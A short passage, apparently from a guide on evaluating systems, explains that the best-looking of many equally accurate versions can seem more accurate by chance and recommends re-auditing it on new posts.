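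The developer should then audit the version that looks best a second time, on new posts. If a developer audited 100 notes from each of 20 versions that were all 90% accurate, the best would appear about 95% accurate by luck alone.
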